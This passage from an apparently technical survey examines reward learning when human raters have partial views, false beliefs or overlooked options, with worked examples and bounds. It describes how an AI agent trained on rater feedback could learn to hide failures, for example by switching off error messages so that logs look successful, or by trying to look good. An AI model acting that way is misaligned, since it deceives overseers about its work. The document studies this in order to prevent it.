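The learner could try to take the rater's false beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues prove that even if the learner knew B exactly and had unlimited comparisons, the rater's choices would determine the return function only up to a constant and a set of differences they call the ambiguity. A change to the returns belongs to this set if some change in the reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible display.

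The installation example has such an ambiguity. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks both cases are equally likely and values the success at 10 points. The learner can conclude only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. They might be worth 10 each, or success might be worth 0 with the messages on and 20 with them off. An AI trained on the second pair of values would switch the messages off.

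Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four settings. The standard learner reached the wrong policy in all four, and a learner that knew B reached the right one in three. The learner that knew B failed in the easier case in the table because of the ambiguity. It succeeded in the harder case, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck because the ambiguity was still there. In the other two settings, the rater's choices left no ambiguity.

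They also describe a case in which a learner that knows B can do worse than one that ignores the rater's limited view, because some return functions that fit all the rater's choices lead to worse behavior than simply trying to look good. Knowing what raters believe therefore does not guarantee safety if their choices don't narrow down the return function enough.

In practice, a learner would know B only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about false dynamics, because their bound on the error grows in proportion to the size of the returns.

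The condition about ambiguity also excludes pairs like Ann and Ben, the two gamblers who both overrated a coin bet that was good for one and bad for the other. If they were raters who could see only whether somebody had accepted the bet, they would make the same choices, so the difference between their values would be part of the ambiguity. Showing them how the coin landed would remove that ambiguity.

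### Describing beliefs by features

Few raters could assign a probability to every trajectory that could have produced a long log. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré instead describe a rater's belief by how strongly the rater thinks certain features are present. These can include features the rater cannot judge, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct.

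Suppose a rater cares about how accurate and polished a report is. Full accuracy is worth 10 points to them, and full polish is worth 1. They can't check accuracy, so they guess it from the writing, treating polished reports as 0.9 accurate and rough ones as 0.3 accurate. They give every polished report 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 points and every rough one 0.3 × 10 = 3.

A learner that treats these ratings as the reports' true values will prefer a polished report full of errors to an accurate rough one. But if it knows how the rater guesses, it can calculate from the ratings of rough reports that accuracy is worth 3 / 0.3 = 10, and then from the ratings of polished ones that polish is worth 10 − 9 = 1. The accurate rough report is therefore worth 10, although the rater gave it 3.

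This works because the rater's beliefs about the two kinds of report differ in a way that lets the learner separate the value of accuracy from the value of polish. Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the value of any trajectory. They prove that a model is complete whenever the real features of each possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the rater believes they see in the displays. If the rater treated all rough reports as wholly inaccurate, these would get 0 points whatever accuracy was worth. The polished reports would still get 10, but the learner couldn't tell how many of those points were for accuracy and how many were for polish.

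The assumptions are strong. The rater's values must be a weighted sum of features, and the learner must know the features, how strongly each is actually present, and how strongly the rater believes it is present. Lang and Forré also assume the rater can state the exact value of each display, though they treat comparisons separately for a special case.

The report example shows why the learner needs to know the rater's beliefs accurately. If the learner assumes the rater believes rough reports are 0.29 accurate, when the rater actually believes 0.3, it infers that accuracy is worth 10.3 and polish 0.7, which are close to the true values. If it assumes 0.2, it infers that accuracy is worth 15 and polish −3.5, so the rater seems to dislike good writing.

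Nobody has a full list of the features a real rater uses. Lang and Forré therefore look for a broader model that covers the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the broader model is also complete, the learner can use it instead. They suggest building one from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on varied data. This could work if a linear formula can translate the foundation model's internal features into the rater's in a way that also fits what the rater believes about each display. The paper is theoretical and proposes this approach for future experiments.

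### False beliefs about the state and about the dynamics

The woman who mixed up two buttons had a false belief about the dynamics, because she knew where she was but not where the buttons would take her. A rater can also have a false belief about the state, such as whether CUDA is now on the computer, even if they know exactly how the installer works.

A false belief about the dynamics can lead to a false belief about the state. Suppose an installer logs only errors, so the log is empty both when the agent succeeds and when it never tries. The rater thinks the agent tries half the time. If they know that half of all attempts succeed, they will see an empty log and give a 33 percent probability that the program is installed. If they wrongly believe that 90 percent of attempts succeed, they will give a probability of 47 percent.

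In Lang and colleagues' model, only the rater's final belief about what happened matters, and it can be wrong for any reason. The model therefore covers false beliefs about the state directly, and false beliefs about the dynamics as far as they change what the rater thinks happened. A rater who sees both trajectories in full can compare them without knowing the dynamics, so a mistake about the dynamics would do no harm.

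B gives probabilities only to trajectories that can occur, so it can't represent a rater who believes in something impossible, such as an installer that works without the driver it requires. Lang and Forré's version can represent such a rater, because the features a rater believes in don't have to match any real trajectory.

If raters judge a plan before the AI carries it out, they also have to predict its results, as the woman did when she pressed a button. Including their predictions would require a trajectory that contains the later events and a display that doesn't show how they turn out.

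### When the learner has the wrong dynamics

The learner can also be wrong about the dynamics. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has records of actions and observations but never sees the underlying states. It estimates the dynamics from such records and uses them to work out, step by step, how likely each state is:

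b′(s′) ∝ Φ(o | s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s), where the sum runs over every state s.

Here b and b′ are the probabilities before and after the step, T is the learner's estimate of the dynamics, and Φ(o | s′) is its estimate of how likely observation o is in state s′. The learner then infers the reward weights from comparisons between pairs of trajectories.

The "inexact dynamics" in the title are the ones the learner uses. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people make choices with the probabilities that the correct T and Φ would give. Their rater can be unsure about the state but has no false beliefs about the dynamics. The results therefore don't cover raters like the one who overestimated how often installations succeed.

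They first show how errors in T and Φ affect the learner's probabilities. After t steps, the average error is at most

c · (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α),

where c is proportional to the errors in the estimated parameters. If α is below 1, old errors fade quickly enough to keep the total limited. With α = 0.5, for instance, it never exceeds 2c. The formula for α is (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ). κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action starts from two different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from two different states overlap. Both run from 0, for no overlap, to 1.

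If the dynamics are deterministic and keep two states apart, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the guarantee does not apply. This happens in the software example because the command to install the driver has no effect if the agent has already stopped, but always works if the agent is just starting. The two cases therefore never lead to the same state.

The second result concerns the reward weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their error is at most

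√d / (ρ√N) + H·M·ε·(1 + H·M·r/2) / (ρ√ζ) + r√ζ.

In this formula, d is the number of features, N the number of comparisons, H the number of steps in a trajectory, M the largest possible size of the features at one step, and r the largest size allowed for the weights. ε is the average error in the learner's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant ζ keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons provide little information about some of the features, and ρ measures how informative the least informative comparison could be.

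Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first term of the bound. The other two terms come from the errors about the state and from ζ. With the recommended ζ, which is roughly proportional to ε, these two terms shrink with the square root of ε, so halving them requires reducing the error to about a quarter of its size. Long trajectories are a problem because ρ falls exponentially with the trajectory length H. If M is 0.1 and r is 1, going from 10 steps to 50 raises 1/ρ from about 10 to about 22,000.

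Zolnouri and Cayci tested each part of the theory in simulations, without human raters. In the first test, with 20 hidden states and 25 steps, the errors in the learner's probabilities rose at first and then leveled off. For the second, they chose five simulated environments that met the theory's conditions. After 20 rounds of learning, the typical error in the estimated model had fallen to about 42 percent of its starting value.

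The third test generated 10 to 50,000 comparisons and set ε directly, at values from 0.05 to 0.30, instead of having the learner estimate the dynamics. The inferred weights became more accurate with more comparisons and were generally less accurate when ε was larger. But the measure of accuracy includes ζ, which grows with ε, so the same error in the weights counts for more when ε is larger. When accuracy was measured by ordinary distance, a larger ε sometimes gave more accurate weights than a smaller one.

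The errors necessarily stayed below the bound. With the settings of the third test and an ε of 0.05, the full formula gives a bound of about 8 even for unlimited comparisons, but no estimate within the allowed range could be off by more than about 4 by the same measure. The bound becomes informative only when ε is below about 0.01.

This second bound requires only that the learner's probabilities be close to the ones people base their choices on, so it would also hold for raters who are wrong about the dynamics if the learner could reconstruct their beliefs.

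## Whether these errors need a category of their own

Bayes' rule suggests that an error can lie in the behavior model, the prior or the feature class. Errors about an overlooked packet of peanuts or a pair of swapped buttons don't obviously fit any of these. In both examples, the learner has a sound prior, a feature class that contains the true values, and the right formula for how people choose. It is wrong only about which options the person considered or what they expected to happen. A designer could treat both as errors in the behavior model or give them a category of their own. This choice may seem pointless, because a learner often can't tell from behavior alone which error occurred.

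### Rewriting both errors as part of the behavior model

Suppose a hotel guest never thinks of the eggs at breakfast. The learner can keep eggs in its choice set and still predict the guest's behavior if it adds a term m to the Boltzmann formula:

P(c | R) = exp(β · Q(c; R) + m(c)) / Σ exp(β · Q(c′; R) + m(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in the assumed choice set.

Here m is 0 for each dish the guest considers and minus infinity for each dish they don't. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the term for eggs drops out of the denominator. An egg lover then chooses porridge over toast 88 percent of the time, as if the learner had taken eggs off its list.

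The term m must be the same for every candidate reward function. If the learner instead put the minus infinity into the reward function, it would predict the same breakfasts, but a robot acting on that reward function would never serve eggs to someone who loves them.

A person's false belief about the dynamics needs no extra term because it already enters the formula through Q. If a learner computes Q for the woman's two buttons from their real wiring, it uses the wrong map from actions to outcomes and so gets the wrong likelihood. Its prior and feature class are unaffected.

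Both rewritings are correct, and if "behavior model" means everything in the likelihood, they settle whether these errors need their own category. But the term then also covers random slips, procrastination and teaching, so calling something an error in the behavior model means only that the error isn't in the prior or the feature class.

One problem with choice sets does count as an error in the prior. It arises when a booking website shows a beach hotel mainly to beach lovers, but the learner starts from the tastes of the average traveler.

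### Does one framework cover every error?

Skalse and Abate define a behavior model broadly, as any function that turns a reward function into a policy. One such function, f, represents the learner's assumptions, another, g, represents the real person, and every error is a difference between the two. They note that earlier papers studied particular errors, such as wrong choice sets or wrong dynamics, and claim that their own framework covers all forms of misspecification.

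False dynamics fit this description well, because f and g can be the same formula with different transition probabilities. An action that the person never considers fits less easily, because the robustness criterion requires that the person never behave in a way that the learner's model rules out. The Boltzmann formula gives every action a probability above zero, so it rules out someone who never takes an available action. Under this criterion, the Boltzmann model is therefore not robust to this error at any tolerance, even a tolerance of 1, the largest possible distance between two reward functions, at which any inference would be close enough.

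This criterion gives the same result for errors that do very different amounts of damage. Suppose two guests both value eggs at 3, porridge at 2 and toast at 0, with β = 1 and breakfast as the only decision. One never considers eggs, and the other never considers toast. A learner that assumes they consider all three dishes will rate the missing dish lower and lower as the data accumulate. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions approaches 0.94 for the guest who overlooks eggs and 0.17 for the guest who overlooks toast. A robot would serve porridge to the first guest, who would have preferred eggs, and would correctly serve eggs to the second.

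Skalse and Abate say that it may sometimes be possible to drop the requirement, depending on how the learner behaves. But if people always overlook some action, dropping it makes the Boltzmann model count as perfectly robust, which is no more informative than the opposite verdict. This happens because the core of the criterion limits the distance between the inferred and true reward functions only where the learner's model can reproduce the person's policy, and the Boltzmann model can never reproduce a policy that always leaves out an action.

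The framework would cover the example if the egg lover considered eggs on one morning in 1,000, because no dish would then have a probability of zero. With unlimited data, the learner would infer that eggs are worth −5.1, porridge 2 and toast 0, a distance of 0.88 from the truth. The framework therefore gives a sensible answer for options that people rarely notice, and fails only for those they never notice.

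Skalse and Abate also acknowledge that the learner generally has to know the set of possible actions, so their framework can't represent a choice outside that set. They leave partly observable environments to future work, so their theorems don't cover raters who judge an AI agent from an incomplete log. The phrase "all forms of misspecification" is best read as all differences between two ways of turning rewards into policies when the states and actions are already agreed.

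### Keeping options and beliefs apart from how people choose

In Jeon and colleagues' framework of reward-rational choice, the choice set is separate from β, which is low for someone who often makes mistakes. Someone who overlooks the eggs has a smaller choice set but may choose from it very reliably.

Modelling the choice set separately from β matters when the learner moves to a new situation. Suppose it has the correct values for the peanut shopper, wrongly assumes they saw both packets, and can fit their purchases only by adjusting β. The best fit is β = 0, which means the shopper picks at random. In the next store, where both packets are at eye level, the learner will therefore ignore choices that are reliable. A learner with a separate choice set could instead attribute the first store's purchases to where the packets were shelved.

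One way to check whether an error concerns a person's knowledge is to ask what they would do if they had the missing facts. The shopper would buy the cheaper packet, and the woman would press the other button. Alice, who put off her tedious task until the last day, already knew everything relevant and would presumably put it off again.

Information also wouldn't help the person who spills coffee because the joystick is hard to control. So an assumed choice set can be wrong about what people notice or what they can do, and only what they notice concerns their knowledge. A category that includes both errors has to cover the person's situation as well as their knowledge.

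A smaller choice set and an m of minus infinity give exactly the same probabilities, so separating them doesn't change what the learner predicts in the first store. The separation helps predict what the person would do with different shelves, controls or information.

### False dynamics as an error in the grounding function

Reward-rational choice has no separate part for a person's beliefs, so the grounding function is the obvious place for them. For the woman at the two-button machine, the grounding function should map the right-hand button to X, because she expects it to take her there. A learner that maps the button to Y has the wrong grounding function but is otherwise correct.

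For demonstrations, the options are normally trajectories, so a woman who ends up at Y is taken to have chosen the trajectory to Y, and the model can't represent what she believed. To represent her belief, the designer has to treat the button presses as the options instead and map each press to what she expected it to do.

Choices with later consequences cause a deeper problem. Suppose a button opens a room that contains a cake and an apple, and the woman then takes one of them. The button stands for a trajectory that ends with cake if she prefers cake, and for one that ends with an apple if she prefers apples. The grounding function would therefore have to depend on her reward function, but in Freedman and colleagues' definition it depends only on the choice. The Bellman equation avoids this problem because it gives the room a separate value under each candidate reward function.

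A designer could keep a fixed grounding function by treating whole plans as options, such as "press the button and take the cake". But this changes the model of how people choose. Suppose the cake, the apple and staying outside are each worth 1 to her. Two of the three plans begin with the button, so applying the Boltzmann formula to whole plans gives a 67 percent chance that she will press it. Applying the formula to each step instead gives 50 percent, if the room is worth as much as the best thing in it.

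False dynamics can therefore count as an error in the grounding function, but only if the designer takes that function to describe what the person expects and chooses the options to match that interpretation.

### When an overlooked option is also a false belief

Someone in a waiting room is reading a magazine, which is worth 1 to them. They would rather be in the garden, which is worth 3, and doing nothing is worth 0. The door to the garden is unlocked, but they don't know that. We can describe their error as the garden missing from their choice set, or as a false belief that pushing the door would leave them where they are.

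Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that the garden is worth 3 or 0 to this person, and β = 1. If it assumes they know that the door opens, seeing them read lowers the probability that the garden is worth 3 from 50 percent to 17 percent. If it corrects either the choice set or the belief, the probability stays at 50 percent, because someone who didn't think they could get to the garden reveals nothing about its value by reading.

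The two descriptions still lead to different predictions. If the door isn't among the person's options, they read 73 percent of the time. If they believe that pushing it does nothing, pushing seems as good as sitting still, so they read only 58 percent of the time and push the door 21 percent of the time. They learn that it opens the first time they push it. With β = 5, they would read 99.3 percent of the time in the first case and 98.7 percent in the second, a difference that is hard to detect by watching. It would be easier to ask whether they had thought of using the door, because someone who believed it was locked might say yes, while someone who had never noticed it would say no.

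Some false beliefs do not correspond to a missing option. The woman at the machine considered both buttons, and the learner's list of her options includes both. No change to that list would lead the learner to infer that she wants X.

### How a wide feature class hides the error

If the learner's reward functions are flexible enough, it may find one that fits a person's behavior perfectly despite being wrong about their options or beliefs. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and suppose that no action has a probability of zero. Consider the reward function

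R(s, a) = log π(a | s).

This reward function reproduces the person's policy exactly, whatever dynamics the learner assumes. The proof uses the soft Bellman equation with β = 1:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

1. Suppose that V is 0 in every state.
2. The term that contains T then disappears, which leaves Q(s, a) = log π(a | s).
3. V(s) is then the logarithm of the sum of all the action probabilities. They add up to 1, and log 1 = 0, so the supposition was correct.
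4. The Boltzmann formula turns Q(s, a) back into the probability π(a | s).

As Skalse and Abate note, the equation has only one solution, so this reward function can't lead to any other policy. The result holds however wrong the learner's dynamics are, because T dropped out in the second step.

The same thing is possible if the value of a state is the value of its best action, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. The reward for an action is then (1/β) · [log π(a | s) − log π(a* | s)], where a* is the person's most likely action in that state. This makes the best action in every state worth 0, so later states again make no difference.

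The woman at the machine presses the right-hand button 73 percent of the time. The corresponding rewards are −0.31 for that button and −1.31 for the other, as if she liked pressing the right-hand one. These rewards fit her choices perfectly, so the data cannot show that she has mixed up the buttons. A robot that acted on these rewards would press the right-hand button for her and take her to Y.

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result allows for absurd theories of how a person plans. Here the learner's theory of planning is fixed and sensible, but letting the learner choose a separate reward for every action in every state is enough to hide the error.

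A reward function with a narrower feature class is less able to fit the behavior exactly, so the error is more likely to show. On the 7-by-7 grid with scrambled buttons, a policy contains 147 independent probabilities, three for each square. A reward function that depends only on the square has 49 numbers, so it can't reproduce most policies exactly. But the error can still go undetected with a narrow class. At the two-button machine, rewards for X and Y alone fit the woman's presses perfectly, as long as the reward for Y is higher.

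A single extra feature can also absorb an error. Suppose a shopper looks only at packets with flashy packaging and chooses among them by price and quantity. One shelf holds two flashy packets, worth 1 and 0 to the shopper, and a dull one worth 3. The shopper always buys something, so with β = 1 they take the better flashy packet 73 percent of the time and never the dull one. A learner that assumes the shopper sees the whole shelf, and has features only for price and quantity, must distort the weights on those features to explain why the shopper never buys the dull packet.

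Now the designer adds a feature for flashy packaging. The learner can give it a weight of 10 and leave the other two weights at their true values. It then predicts that the shopper will take the better flashy packet 73 percent of the time and the dull one 0.02 percent of the time, which is almost exactly right.

Adding the new feature improved the predictions and corrected the weights on price and quantity, but a robot that acts on all three weights will still buy a flashy packet. To buy the dull one, it has to treat the new feature's weight of 10 as a description of what the shopper notices, not what they like. It could then use the 10 to predict purchases, like the term m in the formula for the hotel guest, and leave it out when choosing what to buy. The predictions are the same either way, and which packet the robot buys depends only on how it classifies the 10.

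### What a low β can reveal

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test for missing features. The robot estimates β together with the feature weights instead of using a value fixed in advance. If no set of weights explains what a person does, the best estimate of β is low for every set, as if the person were acting at random. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. The researchers scale each set of weights to the same overall size because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

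In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for every set of weights.

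Two other tasks showed how the test can mislead. In one, the participants again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence from such a path that the person cared about the laptop. In the other task, the participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had the right feature. The best path under its formula went straight down to the table and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Their demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the robot could identify the goal clearly from all 12 together but not from one alone.

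Bobu and colleagues also adapted the test to corrections, in which a person pushes the moving arm. Here the estimate of β depends on how much harder the person pushed than was necessary to produce the same change in the known features. In a user study with 12 people, when the robot lacked the relevant feature, this method brought the arm's movements closer to the intended ones than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference.

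These experiments varied whether the robot had the relevant feature. They didn't test what happens to β when the robot is wrong about a person's options or beliefs, but the simple calculations in the table give some idea. In each row, the learner compares the person's true values with the reverse of those values and looks for the β that best fits their behavior. The shopper sees only the flashy packet and buys it rather than leave with nothing. The woman always presses the button that she thinks leads to X.

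| What the learner gets wrong | Best β for the true values | Best β for the reversed values | Does the test give a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks the shopper chose between the two packets | 0 | as high as possible | no |
| It thinks the shopper chose between the two packets and nothing | 0 | 0.23 | yes |
| It thinks the woman knows how her machine works | 0 | as high as possible | no |
| The same, but she also uses a second machine, which works as she expects | 0 | 0 | yes |

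A low β can therefore result from a missing feature, a wrong choice set or a false belief, and the test doesn't show which. With three options in the assumed set, the shopper's purchase is neither the best nor the worst, so neither set of values explains it well. With two machines, the woman seems to want Y at one and X at the other. In the remaining rows, the reversed values explain everything the person did, so the learner infers the opposite of the truth with a high β. The test misses these cases, which are the most harmful.

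The low β in the task with the table may itself have come from a wrong choice set. Bobu and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of demonstrating this feature, but perhaps the participants never thought of moving the cup straight down. The robot compared each demonstration with 1,500 computer-generated paths. Some of these probably moved the cup straight down, and the robot would have treated them as options the participants had rejected. If the participants never considered those paths, adding a new feature would be the wrong repair.

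False beliefs could also set off the warning during corrections. Someone who misjudges how the arm responds may push it in an inefficient direction. The robot would then give the correction little weight, even if it had a feature for what the person wanted to change.

Bobu and colleagues warn that missing features become harder to detect as the robot's set of reward functions becomes more expressive, because one of the functions will usually fit a person's input fairly well. The reward function log π(a | s) is the extreme case. If the learner could give each button on each machine its own reward, the woman's two machines would no longer conflict, and the learner would lose that sign of an error. Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting much more input, because each piece may fit some reward function but eventually none will fit them all, although in the woman's case a second machine was enough.

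### Making the learner uncertain about options and beliefs

A learner that doesn't know what a person considered can assign a probability to each possible choice set and average over them:

P(R | c) ∝ P(R) · Σ P(C) · P(c | R, C), where the sum runs over every choice set C to which the learner assigns nonzero probability.

Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the peanut shopper having chosen between the flashy packet and nothing, or between the two packets. Seeing them buy the flashy packet lowers the probability it assigns to their true values from 50 to 43 percent, so it remains uncertain about those values. When it was certain that they had seen both packets, the same purchase lowered this probability to 12 percent, which made it confident in the wrong values.

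More purchases of the same kind don't help. If the shopper has the same options on every trip and buys the flashy packet three times, the learner's belief in the true values falls to 36 percent, because someone with the reversed values who saw both packets would buy the flashy one 88 percent of the time, while the real shopper buys it only 73 percent. But if the shopper leaves with nothing on the fourth trip, the learner can rule out the set that contains only the two packets, and its belief in the true values rises to 88 percent.

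This approach makes the reward function harder to identify. If a learner allows for any choice set or any belief, almost any reward function can fit the person's behavior, so the learner has to treat some choice sets and beliefs as unlikely from the start. When several explanations fit the data equally well, its conclusion depends on these starting probabilities.

A better prior over reward functions can't replace them if the learner needs a guarantee for every possible person. Skalse and Abate prove this for standards that treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, for example by whether they rank all policies in the same order. The learner's behavior model is robust to exactly the same errors whichever reward function the learner chooses among those that fit. If two people with different rankings behave identically, as Ann and Ben did, any choice between their reward functions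 will be wrong for one of them.

Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity about a person's rewards, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in a 2021 paper that Skalse and Abate cite. That result assumes a particular model of how people choose, so it doesn't show that varied data would also correct a mistaken belief about what the person knows.

### Separate headings within the behavior model

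The table compares errors about options and beliefs with the other errors in Bayes' rule. The entries describe typical cases, and most have exceptions.

| Error | What it changes | Can behavior reveal it? | Typical effect on the inferred values | Evidence that can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner includes an option the person overlooked or couldn't take | Adds a term to the denominator | Rarely, because the person also avoids options they dislike | Makes the option look bad, and can reverse the values | Asking what they noticed or could do, or showing them the options side by side |
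| The learner leaves out an option the person considered | Removes a term from the denominator | Yes, if the person ever chooses it | Often makes the learner overconfident | More choices, with a record of everything the person takes |
| The learner is wrong about what the person expects | The value of each option | Only if the resulting choices conflict with each other | Treats the actual result as the intended one | Tasks with known goals, or choices between results |
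| The learner is wrong about how the person weighs or picks options | The formula that turns values into choices | Sometimes, through poor predictions | Makes preferences look too strong or too weak, or hides them, as with Alice | Choices made for known rewards |
| The learner lacks a feature | Excludes the true reward function | Often, through a low β, unless a known feature is correlated with the missing one | Shifts weight to correlated features | A new feature and more varied demonstrations |
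| The learner has the wrong prior | The starting probabilities | Yes, if the choices are informative enough | Pulls the values toward what the learner expected | More data |

Errors about options and beliefs don't need a fourth place in Bayes' rule, because the likelihood already contains both the choice set and the expected outcomes. The flashy packaging example gives a good reason to treat them as errors in the likelihood rather than in the feature class. Adding a feature can fit the purchases just as well, but the robot then mistakes a limit on the shopper's attention for a preference.

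Within the behavior model, though, each error should have its own category. A designer who treats them as a low β will expect the shopper to choose badly in every store and the woman to press buttons at random on every machine. Identifying the two errors also requires different evidence. Asking the woman which buttons she considered would not reveal her error, since she considered both, but asking what she thought each one did would be enough to correct the inference.

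The headings can overlap. In the waiting room, a designer could record the unused door as a missing option or as a false belief, and a sign reading "Garden open" would correct both.
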